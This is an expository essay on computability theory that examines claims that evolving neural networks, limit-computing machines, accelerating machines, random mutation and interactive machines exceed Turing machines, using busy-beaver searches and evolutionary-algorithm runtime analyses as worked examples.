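| Constant rational weights | Turing machine | none |
| Constant real weights | Turing machine with polynomial advice | the digits of a weight |
| Changing rational weights | Turing machine with polynomial advice | the schedule of changes |

Given exponential time, the networks in the last two rows can decide every language. This holds whether the changing weights take many values or only two, such as 0 and 1.

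In *Interactive Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks Are Super-Turing*, Cabessa shows how one changing weight can encode any advice. He writes the advice texts one after another, with a 2 before and after each, and turns the resulting word into a fraction in base 6, where the symbols 0, 1 and 2 become the digits 1, 3 and 5. If the advice so far is the single bit 1, the word is 212, and the weight is 5/6 + 3/36 + 5/216 = 203/216, or about 0.94. At each step the weight changes to include the next piece of advice. The rest of the network, whose weights are constant, decodes the fraction and uses the advice as a Turing machine would.

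Cabessa says that the network exceeds a Turing machine only if the pattern of changes is uncomputable. *Expressive Power of Evolving Neural Networks Working on Infinite Input Streams* (Cabessa and Finkel, 2017) made this dependence more precise for networks that read endless streams and have a single changing weight, which is always 0 or 1. The sequence of bits that this weight takes determines which sets of streams the networks can recognise. There is an infinite hierarchy of bit sequences, each of which allows the networks to recognise strictly more than the ones below it.

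### Whether nature could supply the sequence

In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), the logician Martin Davis raised a general objection to such models, including Siegelmann's networks with real weights. If a model accepts uncomputable inputs, he argued, it is no surprise that it produces uncomputable outputs. The theorem at the start of this section supports his objection for evolutionary automata in terminal mode, and Cabessa's own result supports it for evolving networks, since both models lose their extra power without the uncomputable sequence.

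Cabessa and Siegelmann accept the dependence but reply that nature might supply sequences that no program can generate. They write that infinitely precise real numbers are a "pure conceptualization of the mind", whereas changing connections are observable in the brain. They think uncomputable patterns are likely wherever the influences on a system do not come from a man-made Turing machine, and add that the randomness in quantum physics necessarily leads to uncomputable behaviour.

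Siegelmann also argues, in *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, that a Turing machine can compute only what it has been programmed for and cannot learn or adapt, so living things must compute in some other way. This does not follow, because a learning rule is itself a program, and the changes it makes to a network are computable from the rule and the data. Ordinary computers train neural networks this way. Biology shows that connections change, but the argument works only if they change according to a schedule that no program could produce.

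It is hard to see how observation could establish that a synapse changes on an uncomputable schedule. Any finite record, even one of a billion successive changes, is compatible with a computable schedule, because some program prints it, if only by containing all its bits. Only a physical theory could give grounds for believing that the whole sequence is uncomputable, and quantum randomness is the best candidate. But an uncomputable random sequence can still be useless as advice. To solve the halting problem, the weight has to supply the right bits, and Cabessa and Siegelmann do not identify a natural process that would produce them.

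Cabessa and Siegelmann's own results show that noise is a practical difficulty. If continuous random noise disturbs the neurons' activity, however slightly, networks with changing weights can recognise no more than a finite automaton can. Random input that arrives as separate bits does not weaken the networks. Cabessa and Siegelmann leave open which kind of noise occurs in real neural networks.

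## Answers reached only in the limit

A single fixed program, without an uncomputable sequence to help it, can settle questions that no halting program decides, if we take its result to be the answer it eventually stops revising. Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* formalized this idea, decades before anyone applied it to evolution.

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, loosened the ordinary decision procedure in two ways. The procedure may change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody needs to be able to tell whether the latest answer is the last. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, described algorithms that produce an infinite sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if all its guesses from some point on are correct and the same.

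For a yes-or-no problem, the definition runs as follows. A set A is limit-computable if some program takes any item x and any time t, always halts with a guess f(x, t) of 0 or 1, and satisfies

lim f(x, t) = 1 if x belongs to A, and lim f(x, t) = 0 if it does not,

as t goes to infinity. Since the guesses are whole numbers, having a limit means that they eventually stop changing. Each guess is the result of an ordinary finite computation.

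The loop that guesses "no" until a program halts fits this definition, with f(p, t) equal to 1 if p has halted within t steps and 0 otherwise. If p halts after five steps, the guesses from t = 0 onwards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … . If q never halts, its guesses are always 0, so the two sequences are identical up to t = 4. Swapping 0 and 1 gives a procedure that identifies, in the limit, the programs that run forever. The set of those programs is not computably enumerable, so some sets can be decided in the limit even though no program can list exactly their members.

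The halting guess changes at most once, but other problems need more revisions. To find out whether exactly one of two programs halts, a procedure can start with "no", switch to "yes" when one halts, and return to "no" if the other halts. Putnam calls a problem k-trial if some procedure never needs more than k changes on any input, and proves that these problems are exactly the ones that can be built from computably enumerable sets with "and", "or" and "not". A limit-computable problem need not have such a cap. To find out whether an odd number of programs in a list halt, a procedure can start with "no" and reverse its answer each time one halts, so a longer list may require more reversals.

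### The limit lemma

By the limit lemma, a set is limit-computable if and only if a program with an oracle for the halting problem decides it. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* credits the lemma to the logician Joseph Shoenfield. Putnam's first theorem amounts to the same result.

Suppose first that a program computes guesses f(x, t) that settle for every x. A second program, with the oracle, goes through t = 0, 1, 2, … . At each t, it uses the oracle to determine whether a search for a later guess different from f(x, t) would halt. If the search would not halt, f(x, t) is the final guess, so the program outputs it and halts. This happens after finitely many queries because the guesses settle.

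Now suppose that a program M decides A with the help of the oracle. An ordinary program can simulate M by approximating the oracle's answers. To compute the guess at time t, it runs M on x for t steps. Whenever M queries the oracle about whether a program halts, the simulation runs that program for t steps and answers "yes" if it has halted by then and "no" otherwise. If M has not finished after t steps, the guess is 0. Early guesses may rest on a false "no". But with the true oracle, M halts after finitely many steps, so it makes only finitely many queries. Once t exceeds that running time and the running time of every halting program M queries about, all the simulated answers are correct and the guess no longer changes.

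Cockshott and Michaelson note that Turing's 1939 paper contains an outline of a proof that machines with an oracle cannot solve their own halting problem. By the lemma, the halting problem for programs that consult the halting oracle is therefore not limit-computable.

A more familiar question that cannot be answered even in the limit is whether a program halts on every input. Suppose that, for every program p, computable guesses g(p, t) settled on the right answer as t grows. A standard construction gives a program d that can use its own text. On input n, d looks for a time t later than n at which g(d, t) is "no", and halts if it finds one. If the guesses about d settle on "yes", then for large n there is no such time, so d runs forever on those inputs and "yes" is wrong. If they settle on "no", d always finds a later "no", so it halts on every input and "no" is wrong.

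### Where inductive Turing machines belong

Burgin's inductive Turing machines apply the same idea to a machine with separate tapes for input, work and output. Burgin and Eberbach define the result as the word on the output tape when the machine halts in a final state, or the word that remains there if the tape stops changing while the machine keeps running. In his 2024 paper, Eberbach lists the power of these machines among the open problems, but also writes that evolutionary finite automata can be more expressive.

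Simple inductive Turing machines, whose memory is an ordinary tape, decide exactly the limit-computable sets, which are the sets a Turing machine with a halting oracle can decide. If a simple machine settles on "yes" or "no" for every input, let f(x, t) be 1 if its output tape reads "yes" after t steps and 0 otherwise. A program can compute f, and f(x, t) converges to the machine's final answer as t grows, so the set is limit-computable. Conversely, if a set is the limit of a computable f, a simple machine can decide it by computing f(x, 0), f(x, 1), f(x, 2) and so on, and rewriting its output only when the value changes. Each simple machine has a finite program, so there are too few of them to decide every language.

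These machines can accept some languages that they can't decide, because acceptance doesn't require the output to settle for words outside the language. One example is the set of programs that run forever on at least one input. To accept it, a machine writes "yes" and runs the given program on input 0. If the program halts, the machine changes "yes" to "no" and back, then moves on to input 1. The output settles on "yes" if the program runs forever on some input, and otherwise keeps changing forever. The previous proof shows that no machine can decide this set in the limit, since deciding it would also reveal which programs halt on every input.

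Burgin also defines machines of higher order. A machine of order n produces the connections between the memory cells of a machine of order n + 1, so a run of the higher-order machine can start with the results of an earlier limit process already in memory. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that finitely many limits, applied to functions of a simple computable kind, yield every function definable in arithmetic. Two limits can determine whether p halts on every input. Let h(p, n, t) be 1 if p halts within t steps on each of the inputs 0 to n, and 0 otherwise. As t grows, h settles at 1 if p halts on all of those inputs, and at 0 if it doesn't. As n then grows, these settled values settle at 1 if p halts on every input, and at 0 if it doesn't. But an observer would need the result of an infinite process for each n before the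 second process could begin.

Burgin and Eberbach's limit Turing machines allow outputs that approach a limit in some topology, meaning some definition of closeness between words. They state that with the discrete topology these machines "coincide with Turing machines". This must be a slip, because in the discrete topology a sequence converges only if it eventually stays constant. Inductive Turing machines use the same rule for their outputs, so the limit machines coincide with those instead.

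Evolutionary algorithms with unbounded generations exceed Turing computability in one sense. If a single program generates all the level automata, each automaton always halts, and the result is the "yes" or "no" on which the population eventually settles, then evolutionary automata decide exactly the limit-computable sets. The extra power comes from reading the result this way, and any other program that runs forever gains as much when its result is read the same way.

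### An elitist search for busy beavers

A search for the busy beaver champion shows how an evolutionary process can reach a final answer without any sign that it is final. Among Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, some run forever when started on a tape of zeros. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting. Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 to give a simple example of an uncomputable function. A program that could compute S(n) could determine whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never stops.

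Now let the population be a single n-state machine. In generation t, variation proposes the next machine from a list of all of them, starting again from the top after the last, and selection runs the newcomer for t steps. Its fitness is the number of steps it took to halt, or zero if it has not halted. Selection is elitist, meaning that it always keeps the best individual found so far, so only a machine with a longer halting run can replace the current one. Every machine gets its turn again and again with a larger allowance of steps, and the list is finite, so after finitely many generations the population is a champion and never changes again. (Candidates drawn at random would also lead to a champion, with probability one.)

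*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, completed in 2024, that S(5) = 47,176,870. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. On the second pass through the list, each is allowed more than 16 trillion steps, far more than the champion needs. The search has therefore found a champion by the end of that pass, after about 33 trillion generations at most. The run gives no sign of this, and the program goes on proposing and rejecting machines.

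No program can watch the search and, for every n, eventually announce correctly that the current machine is final. If one could, we could find out whether an n-state machine halts by waiting for the announcement, reading off the record number of steps and running the machine for that long. This would decide whether an arbitrary machine halts when started on a tape of zeros, which no program can do. The same argument rules out any computable upper bound on the number of generations the search needs.

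A program may still make the announcement for particular values of n. For n = 5, it only has to compare the record with 47,176,870. This relies on a proof about all the other machines, which the search does not supply.

The history of the busy beaver problem shows that a search can find the final answer long before anyone proves it is final. Human searchers have in effect used elitist selection since the 1960s, because they replace a record only when they find a longer run. In 1983, a competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870. Nobody knew for 35 years that this was the final answer. In 1990, Allen Brady, who had established S(4), predicted that no one would ever prove it.

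The proof had to show that no other machine runs longer and then halts. Blanchard and colleagues removed redundant machines, which left 181,385,789. They then wrote programs that each recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because none of these programs could classify them. One behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one, before it enters an infinite loop. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument.

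The record for six-state machines has kept changing. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, maintained by the online collaboration that solved the five-state case, lists the successive records, some of which appear below. A tower of 10s is a stack of exponents, so a tower of three 10s is 10 to the power 10¹⁰.

| Year | Longest known halting run of a six-state machine, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 436 |
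| 1982 | 4,208,824 |
| 1990 | about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2000 | more than 6 × 10⁹²⁵ |
| 2010 | more than 7 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |
| 2022 | more than a tower of fifteen 10s |
| 2025 | more than a tower of 11 million 10s |

A machine found in June 2025 exceeds the last figure in the table. On 30 October 2026, 608 machines were still undecided, not counting equivalent ones. Another obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about repeated arithmetic.

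Practitioners often stop an evolutionary algorithm when progress stalls. The six-state busy beaver record did not change between 2010 and 2022, and then it rose enormously. The five-state record has not changed since 1989 because it was already the maximum. Someone who saw only the two lists of records could not have told which plateau was permanent.

For large enough n, even mathematical proof cannot certify the answer. A second program could run alongside the search, go through every proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and stop if one establishes the value of S(n). Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in this theory and halts only if it finds one. A proof of the value of S(748) would show whether that machine halts, and so whether the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,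 a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If set theory is consistent, the second program will therefore never stop for n = 748, although the search settles on a champion after finitely many generations.

### Whether an unannounced answer counts

Cockshott and Michaelson would not call this computing S(n), because they hold that a procedure that never terminates is not effective. Their example is a script that tries to build a directory of all directories that contain no link to themselves. After its first pass, the script adds the new directory to itself, then has to remove it, then add it again, and so on forever, so it never produces a finished directory even though each step is easy to carry out.

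The inductive convention gives no result for this script either, because the directory never stops changing. It does distinguish such a process from the busy beaver search, whose output settles. Burgin and Eberbach stress this difference, writing that inductive machines "obtain results even in the case when their operation is not terminated" and so can reach exact solutions in finitely many steps.

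The best defence of their position is that a correct answer is useful before anyone knows it to be final. Anyone who relied on the five-state record after 1989, for example, was right. Putnam similarly compared these procedures to "empirical" methods and observed that someone who always assumes the latest answer is correct will make only finitely many mistakes.

But no computable function of the question bounds the number of those days, so the policy offers little to someone who must make a single irreversible decision. Someone who relied on the six-state record in 2015 was wrong, but had no less reason for confidence than someone who relied on the five-state record, which was correct. An ordinary program that stops at generation t can also print whatever an observer can read at that generation. The super-Turing power lies in the relation between the input and an eventual output, and no one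 who receives that output knows at the time that it is final.

Anyone with a laptop and room to add memory can build a process that reaches its answers only in the limit. Cockshott and Michaelson apply the stricter of the two standards for a new model of computation. Such a process meets their requirement that it be physically realisable, but not their requirement that it decide a problem for which Turing machines can only confirm the positive cases, because its user cannot always tell when it has settled on the right answer.

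### Completing the infinite run

An accelerating Turing machine would take 1, ½, ¼, … of a moment over its successive steps, so an observer could read its answer after two moments and know that no revision can follow. If the output square changes only finitely often, it then holds the limit of the machine's guesses. Such a machine therefore decides exactly the sets for which an ordinary computer's guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. This also settles the power of accelerating machines, which Eberbach leaves open, at least if they perform a single infinite run and their output settles.

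The rules of a Turing machine do not determine what a square holds after infinitely many steps if its symbol changes infinitely often, because there is no last step. They do not determine the position of the head either. In 2000, Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis supplied the missing rules with their infinite time Turing machines. After infinitely many steps, the head returns to the start of the tape and the machine enters a special limit state. A square holds 1 if it held 1 at arbitrarily late steps, and 0 otherwise. The machine then continues, through further infinite runs if necessary.

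This rule lets the machine decide in one completed run whether a program p halts on every input, a question that no computable sequence of guesses can settle in the limit. The machine runs p on input 0, then on input 1, and so on, and flashes a square from 0 to 1 and back each time p halts. If p halts on every input, the square flashes infinitely often and holds 1 at the limit. If p runs forever on some input, the flashes stop and the square holds 0.

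With further runs, these machines can decide every statement about whole numbers, however many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in it. Hamkins and Lewis showed that they can go further and decide whether an ordering of the whole numbers contains an infinite descending sequence. But none of these machines can decide the halting problem for machines of their own kind.

Philosophers disagree about whether an accelerating machine would itself compute the answer. Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir, in *Do Accelerating Turing Machines Compute the Uncomputable?* (2011), point out that the term covers two devices. Some writers count the situation after two moments as a stage of the run, but Copeland and Shagrir argue that such a device is not a Turing machine, since a Turing machine has no stage that comes after infinitely many others. Other writers count only the finite stages. The machine then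 never reaches a stage at which it has established that p runs forever, so it does not compute the halting function in what Copeland and Shagrir call the internal sense.

An outside observer who looks at the square after two moments still learns the right answer, and they accept this as computation in an external sense. They add the condition that a Turing machine must be an idealised device that works in time, because a purely mathematical object has no speed and nobody can look at it after two moments. Their analysis seems right, and it attributes the extra power to the timing and the observer rather than to the program.

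### Physical obstacles

Cockshott and Michaelson argue that the speed of light limits signals between the parts of an accelerating machine. It also limits the machine's tape head. If the squares are one millimetre wide, the first move takes one second, and each later move takes half as long as the one before, the head has to exceed the speed of light by its fortieth move. The head cannot avoid this by staying where it is, because simulating an arbitrary program may need more and more tape.

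Energy is another obstacle. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E takes at least h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. Halving the step time therefore doubles the energy required. A one-microsecond step needs less than 10⁻²⁷ joules. After 200 halvings, a step needs about 3 × 10³² joules, roughly what the Sun radiates in eight days, and infinitely many steps remain.

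One might try to avoid an infinite run by storing infinitely many digits in a single physical quantity, as in the neural networks with real weights. Cockshott and Michaelson work through a simple case, in which the position of a slider on a one-metre rail represents a number between 0 and 1. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more exactly the slider's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes, and so the sooner it drifts away. The position must last at least as long as light takes to travel to the slider and back, or no one can read it. For a slider of mass m at distance x, these two conditions give

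(Δx)² > 2xh / (4πmc),

where Δx is the uncertainty in position and c is the speed of light. With a mass of one kilogram and a distance of one metre, Δx must exceed about 6 × 10⁻²² metres, so the slider can store about 70 bits.

Each extra bit halves the permitted error and so requires four times the mass. At about 111 bits, the slider would have nearly the mass of the Earth. A digital tape needs only one more square for each extra bit, but after any finite time it holds only finitely many bits.

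## Random mutation and guarantees of convergence

The variation and selection operators of an evolutionary algorithm usually depend on chance, whereas the transition function of a Turing machine fixes every move. An ordinary program cannot generate genuinely random bits, but access to such bits adds computing power only if they help a program answer a question that no ordinary program can answer.

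Suppose that a coin-tossing program answers a yes-or-no question, halts however the coins fall, and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. For a given input, its possible runs form a tree that splits in two at each toss. If the tree were infinite, at least one branch at the first toss would contain infinitely many further tosses. The same would be true at the next toss along that branch, and so on, which would give a run that never ends. Since every run ends, the tree is finite (König's lemma). An ordinary program can therefore follow every branch, add up the probabilities of those that end in "yes", and answer "yes" if the total exceeds 1/2. If the original program tosses at most ten coins, there are at most 1,024 branches to follow. The simulation may be slow, but it always halts with the right answer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) uses this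 argument to show that randomness does not overcome the limits on a gate that has to judge proposed improvements.

Some programs halt only with probability one, such as a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads. Their trees can be infinite, but the simulation still works because it stops as soon as the finished branches with the same answer have a total probability above 1/2.

### What a random sequence can settle

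De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro (1956) proved a more general theorem in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*. It covers machines that may run forever, listing the members of a set as they go. Each machine has a coin that lands heads with probability p, where p is computable, meaning that a program can print its digits one after another, as it can for a fair coin. If such a machine has any positive probability of listing exactly the set S, then S is computably enumerable.

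For a fair coin, the proof can go as follows. Suppose the machine lists exactly S with probability one in a million. By Lebesgue's density theorem, there is some finite series of tosses after which this probability exceeds 0.9. After those tosses, the machine lists each member of S with probability above 0.9 and each non-member with probability below 0.1. An ordinary program with the series built in can go through longer and longer continuations, add up for each x the probability of those in which the machine has listed x, and print x once the total passes 1/2. It prints exactly the members of S. We may not know which series to build in, but the program exists because the series is finite.

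This also answers Eberbach's suggestion that practitioners could find the next level automaton by random mutation. If a single program mutates the automata by flipping fair coins, the terminal language may differ from run to run, but any language that results with positive probability is computably enumerable.

The theorem can look wrong at first because, as Phillips objects in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, the tosses of a fair coin are themselves uncomputable with probability one. The chance that n tosses match a given sequence is 1/2ⁿ, so the chance that an infinite series of tosses matches it throughout is zero. Only countably many sequences are computable, and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero. A machine that copies its tosses therefore almost surely prints a sequence no program could print.

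But the theorem concerns a set specified in advance, and the copying machine has probability zero of printing any particular infinite sequence. To solve the halting problem, its tosses would have to match the right answer for every program, and the chance of matching even the first 100 is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Likewise, an evolutionary automaton whose level automata each accept or pass on the next word according to a coin toss almost surely accepts a language that no Turing machine accepts, but it has probability zero of accepting the language of any such problem specified in advance.

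An uncomputable bias would change the result. De Leeuw and colleagues described a machine that takes the first 100ˢ tosses, calculates the proportion of heads and prints the s-th binary digit of that proportion. If the binary digits of the coin's bias encoded the answers to the halting problem, anyone could learn them by tossing the coin often enough. But even an efficient method needs on the order of 4ⁿ tosses to learn n digits, or about a trillion tosses for twenty digits.

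Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so one might expect the exact bias p of a physical coin to be uncomputable too. A machine with such a coin could list the positions and values of the digits of p, which no ordinary program can do. But unless those digits encode something useful, the list only describes the coin. The coin plays the same role as the infinitely precise weight in a neural network, and in both cases the difficulty is explaining how the right digits got there. In an evolutionary algorithm, the programmer normally sets the mutation rate to a computable value such as 1/n.

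### Convergence to the optimum

Researchers in evolutionary computation have long asked whether random variation is certain to find the best solution if it continues forever. The standard genetic algorithm applies crossover and mutation to a fixed number of bit strings and selects strings with probability proportional to their fitness. *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) shows that this algorithm does not converge to the best solution, meaning that the probability that the population contains an optimal string does not approach one.

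Rudolph's proof treats the whole population as the state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Mutation can flip any combination of bits, so any population can turn into any other in a single generation. The probability of each population, including those without an optimal string, therefore settles at a fixed positive value, and the algorithm finds and loses the optimum infinitely often.

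Suppose a population consists of two one-bit strings, the string 0 has fitness 1 and the string 1 has fitness 3, and each bit flips with probability 10 per cent. Although selection strongly favours the string 1, about 16 per cent of generations in the long run do not contain it.

Rudolph's remedy was to store a copy of the best string found so far where the genetic operators cannot alter it. The probability that this copy is optimal approaches one. Other researchers had already proved convergence for elitist selection, in which the best string is kept and also produces offspring. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* later answered a question of Rudolph's by showing that several common ways of rescaling the fitness values do not make the algorithm converge, provided the mutation rate stays above some positive value.

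Eberbach offers a short proof that elitist evolutionary algorithms converge. He assumes that the variation operators are complete, meaning that they can reach any point in the search space. The proof has two steps:

1. Every point has a nonzero probability of being reached, so over infinitely many generations the algorithm explores all of them, including the optimum.
2. Elitist selection never discards the best individual, so once the algorithm has found the optimum it keeps it.

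The first step needs a stronger premise, because the probability of reaching the optimum could shrink so fast over the generations that the search never finds it. If this probability is always at least some fixed δ > 0, then the probability of missing the optimum for t generations is at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, which approaches zero. For strings of n bits that each flip with a fixed probability q of at most 1/2, δ can be qⁿ, since the least likely mutation flips every bit. With this addition, the proof is correct for finite search spaces and much shorter than Rudolph's.

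Rudolph's *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies* gives conditions under which evolutionary algorithms converge without elitism, so Eberbach goes too far when he adds that elitism is required to keep the optimum.

None of this exceeds Turing computability if the search space is finite and the fitness function is computable. An ordinary program can evaluate all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, output the best and halt. This program is certain to succeed, and it halts only when the search is complete. The elitist algorithm succeeds only with probability one and may have no way to detect that it has found an optimum. Rudolph remarked that convergence in infinite time is therefore of no practical interest, and that the more useful question is how long the search takes.

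### How long the search takes

The simplest algorithm for which theorists have answered this question is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one parent and one child. The parent starts as a random string of n bits. Each step copies the parent and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n to produce the child. The child replaces the parent if it is at least as fit.

If the fitness is the number of 1s, a parent with s zeros left has probability s/n × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else, which is at least s/(en). The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/s steps. Adding up these bounds for s = n, n − 1, …, 1 gives an average total of at most roughly e·n·ln n steps. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that the average time is of order n ln n for every linear function,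 in which each bit contributes a fixed amount to the fitness. They also found a quadratic function for which it is exponential.

Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, worked out the average for counting ones much more exactly. With rounded constants, as in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), it is

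e·n·ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.5978,

plus an error that vanishes as n grows. For n = 20, the first term is 163 and the whole formula gives about 130 steps. Once a single zero is left, the algorithm needs another 53 steps on average, because it must flip that bit and leave the other nineteen alone.

A deceptive function leads the same algorithm away from the optimum. Suppose fitness is the number of 0s in the string, except that the string of all 1s has the highest fitness. The algorithm almost always climbs to the string of all 0s, and from there only the string of all 1s is an improvement. Reaching it requires all n bits to flip in the same step, which has probability 1/nⁿ. For n = 20, the average wait is 20²⁰ steps, or about 10²⁶. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need 3.3 billion years, although it could evaluate all the strings in about a millisecond.

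| Search over strings of 20 bits | Order of growth | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) algorithm, counting ones | n ln n | about 130 |
| Exhaustive search, any function | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 at most |
| (1+1) algorithm, deceptive function | nⁿ | about 10²⁶ |

On the deceptive function, exhaustive search in random order finds the optimum after (2ⁿ + 1)/2 evaluations on average, or about 524,000 for n = 20. According to *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, no method that learns about such functions only by evaluating strings can do better in general. On the counting-ones function, a program without randomness can beat the evolutionary algorithm by flipping each bit in turn and keeping the improvements, which takes 20 steps for n = 20.

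Even small traps can make evolution slower than exhaustive search. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) considers strings made of m deceptive blocks of k bits each, for which the (1+1) algorithm needs at most on the order of (mk)ᵏ ln m steps. With four blocks of five bits, a block stuck at 00000 has a one in 3.2 million chance per step of flipping to 11111, while exhaustive search has to check at most about a million strings.

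Other operators can greatly speed up the search. Hwang and colleagues cite a problem that an algorithm with both crossover and mutation solves in polynomial time, while the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time. The (1+1) algorithm still finds the optimum of any fitness function on n bits in at most nⁿ steps on average, because each step has at least a one in nⁿ chance of producing the optimum from any parent.

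### Infinite search spaces

Genetic programming has no such bound if its programs can grow without limit, because the search space is then infinite. Eberbach's two conditions, completeness and elitism, do not guarantee convergence in such a space. Suppose the individuals are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, where 0 is the fittest and larger numbers are fitter among the rest, as with f(0) = 1 and f(x) = x/(x + 1) for every other x. For each k ≥ 1, mutation moves the parent up k places with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and down k places with the same probability. Selection discards children that are below 0 or less fit than the parent.

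Every number can turn into every other, so variation is complete. But a parent x jumps to 0 with probability only 1/2ˣ⁺¹, while it moves to a higher number with probability 1/2. A search that starts at 1 therefore has a probability of 8/15, or about 53 per cent, of climbing forever and never finding 0.

Rudolph (1996) showed in *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* that an elitist algorithm converges in any space if, for every margin of error, its probability of moving from any population to a solution within that margin of the optimum stays above some fixed positive value. The margin is necessary when searching real numbers because the usual mutations hit any single point with probability zero. If the best value occurs at only one point, with nothing nearly as good around it, the search will almost surely never find it.

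In an infinite search space, an algorithm also cannot confirm that it has found the maximum by checking every candidate. For a program p, let f(t) be 1 if p halts at exactly step t, and 0 otherwise. This fitness function is easy to compute, but finding its maximum value means determining whether p halts. If the algorithm repeatedly draws t at random, choosing each t with probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, and keeps the best value found, the stored value reaches the maximum with probability one. But while the stored value is 0, the search cannot establish whether that value is final.

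Eberbach writes that evolutionary processes in general need infinitely many steps to reach an optimum, and that this makes them more powerful than Turing machines. In this example, however, the search reaches the maximum after finitely many steps. The answer is limit-computable, and a deterministic program that tries t = 0, 1, 2, … in order is certain to reach it.

Coin tosses do not enlarge the class of limit-computable sets either. Suppose a program's random guesses settle on the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every item. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can calculate, to any precision, the probability that the guesses stay at "yes" from time t onwards, and likewise for "no". It increases t until one of these probabilities is clearly above 1/2, then gives that answer. By the limit lemma, a program with neither coin tosses nor an oracle can therefore settle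 on the same answers.

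## Feedback from an environment and uncomputable fitness

An environment might give an evolutionary algorithm information about the problem it has to solve, which coin tosses do not. When engineers evolve a robot's controller by letting robots drive around, the fitness values come from the world, and perhaps no program could predict them. Wegner and Eberbach based their case about robotics on this idea, arguing that robots interact with uncomputable environments more complex than the robots themselves.

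### Wegner's interaction machines

In 1997, Wegner introduced interaction machines, which are Turing machines with added input and output actions that let them exchange messages with their surroundings while they run. He gave two reasons why no Turing machine can match their behaviour. The informal one was that a Turing machine cannot handle the passage of time or events that happen during a computation. The formal one was that no finite tape can hold the input, because an adversary outside the machine's control can always add more. He therefore modelled inputs as infinite sequences, which outnumber finite tapes.

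Wegner's simplest example is a machine that repeats every message it receives. He held that even this machine has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, since it can mimic any Turing machine and any stream of input. He compared it to someone who knows no chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other board, and so scores one point out of two. But the copyist plays well only because the masters do, and the machine likewise outputs an uncomputable stream only if it receives one. Its one-line program runs on any computer, so the vast number of possible input streams does not make its task hard.

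Wegner also used Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose winding path home reflects the shape of the beach rather than any complexity in the ant. He concluded that no algorithm can describe how ants behave on beaches, because none can describe the set of all possible beaches. But an algorithm for the ant only has to respond to the ground in front of the ant, and the same short program can do that on every beach.

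### Persistent Turing machines

In *Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction*, Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2001) formalized the idea as a persistent Turing machine, which has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape. It receives a word from the environment, computes, outputs a word and waits for the next input. The work tape keeps its contents from one round to the next.

Their example is a latch, which outputs 1 in the first round and afterwards outputs the first bit of the previous input:

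| Round | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

A machine that wipes its work tape after every round cannot behave like the latch. If it can respond to 0 with 0 in the third round, it can also do so in the first, when the latch always outputs 1. Goldin and colleagues use this argument to prove that persistent machines have more possible behaviours than "amnesic" ones, which they take to represent the classical view of Turing machines. Goldin and Wegner had already called persistent machines more expressive than Turing machines in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (1998), but they defined expressiveness by observable behaviour rather than by the functions a machine can compute.

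The latch exceeds the amnesic machine only in memory. If an ordinary Turing machine receives the earlier inputs along with the current one, it can produce the same outputs. In general, let w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ be the inputs so far. If a persistent machine makes no arbitrary choices and finishes every round, its output in round i is

yᵢ = g(w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ),

and a Turing machine can compute g by starting with a blank work tape and working through the rounds in order. Goldin and colleagues themselves use no oracle and describe their machine as a minimal extension of the classical one.

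### Replaying the inputs

Cockshott and Michaelson reply to Wegner with an example based on the teletypes of Turing's day, which could record keystrokes on paper tape and later read the tape in place of a typist. Suppose a computer starts with a simple learning program and people teach it by typing, while the teletype records every keystroke until the end of the computer's working life. If an identical machine with the same starting program then reads the tape, it goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. Programmers have long used such recordings to test software.

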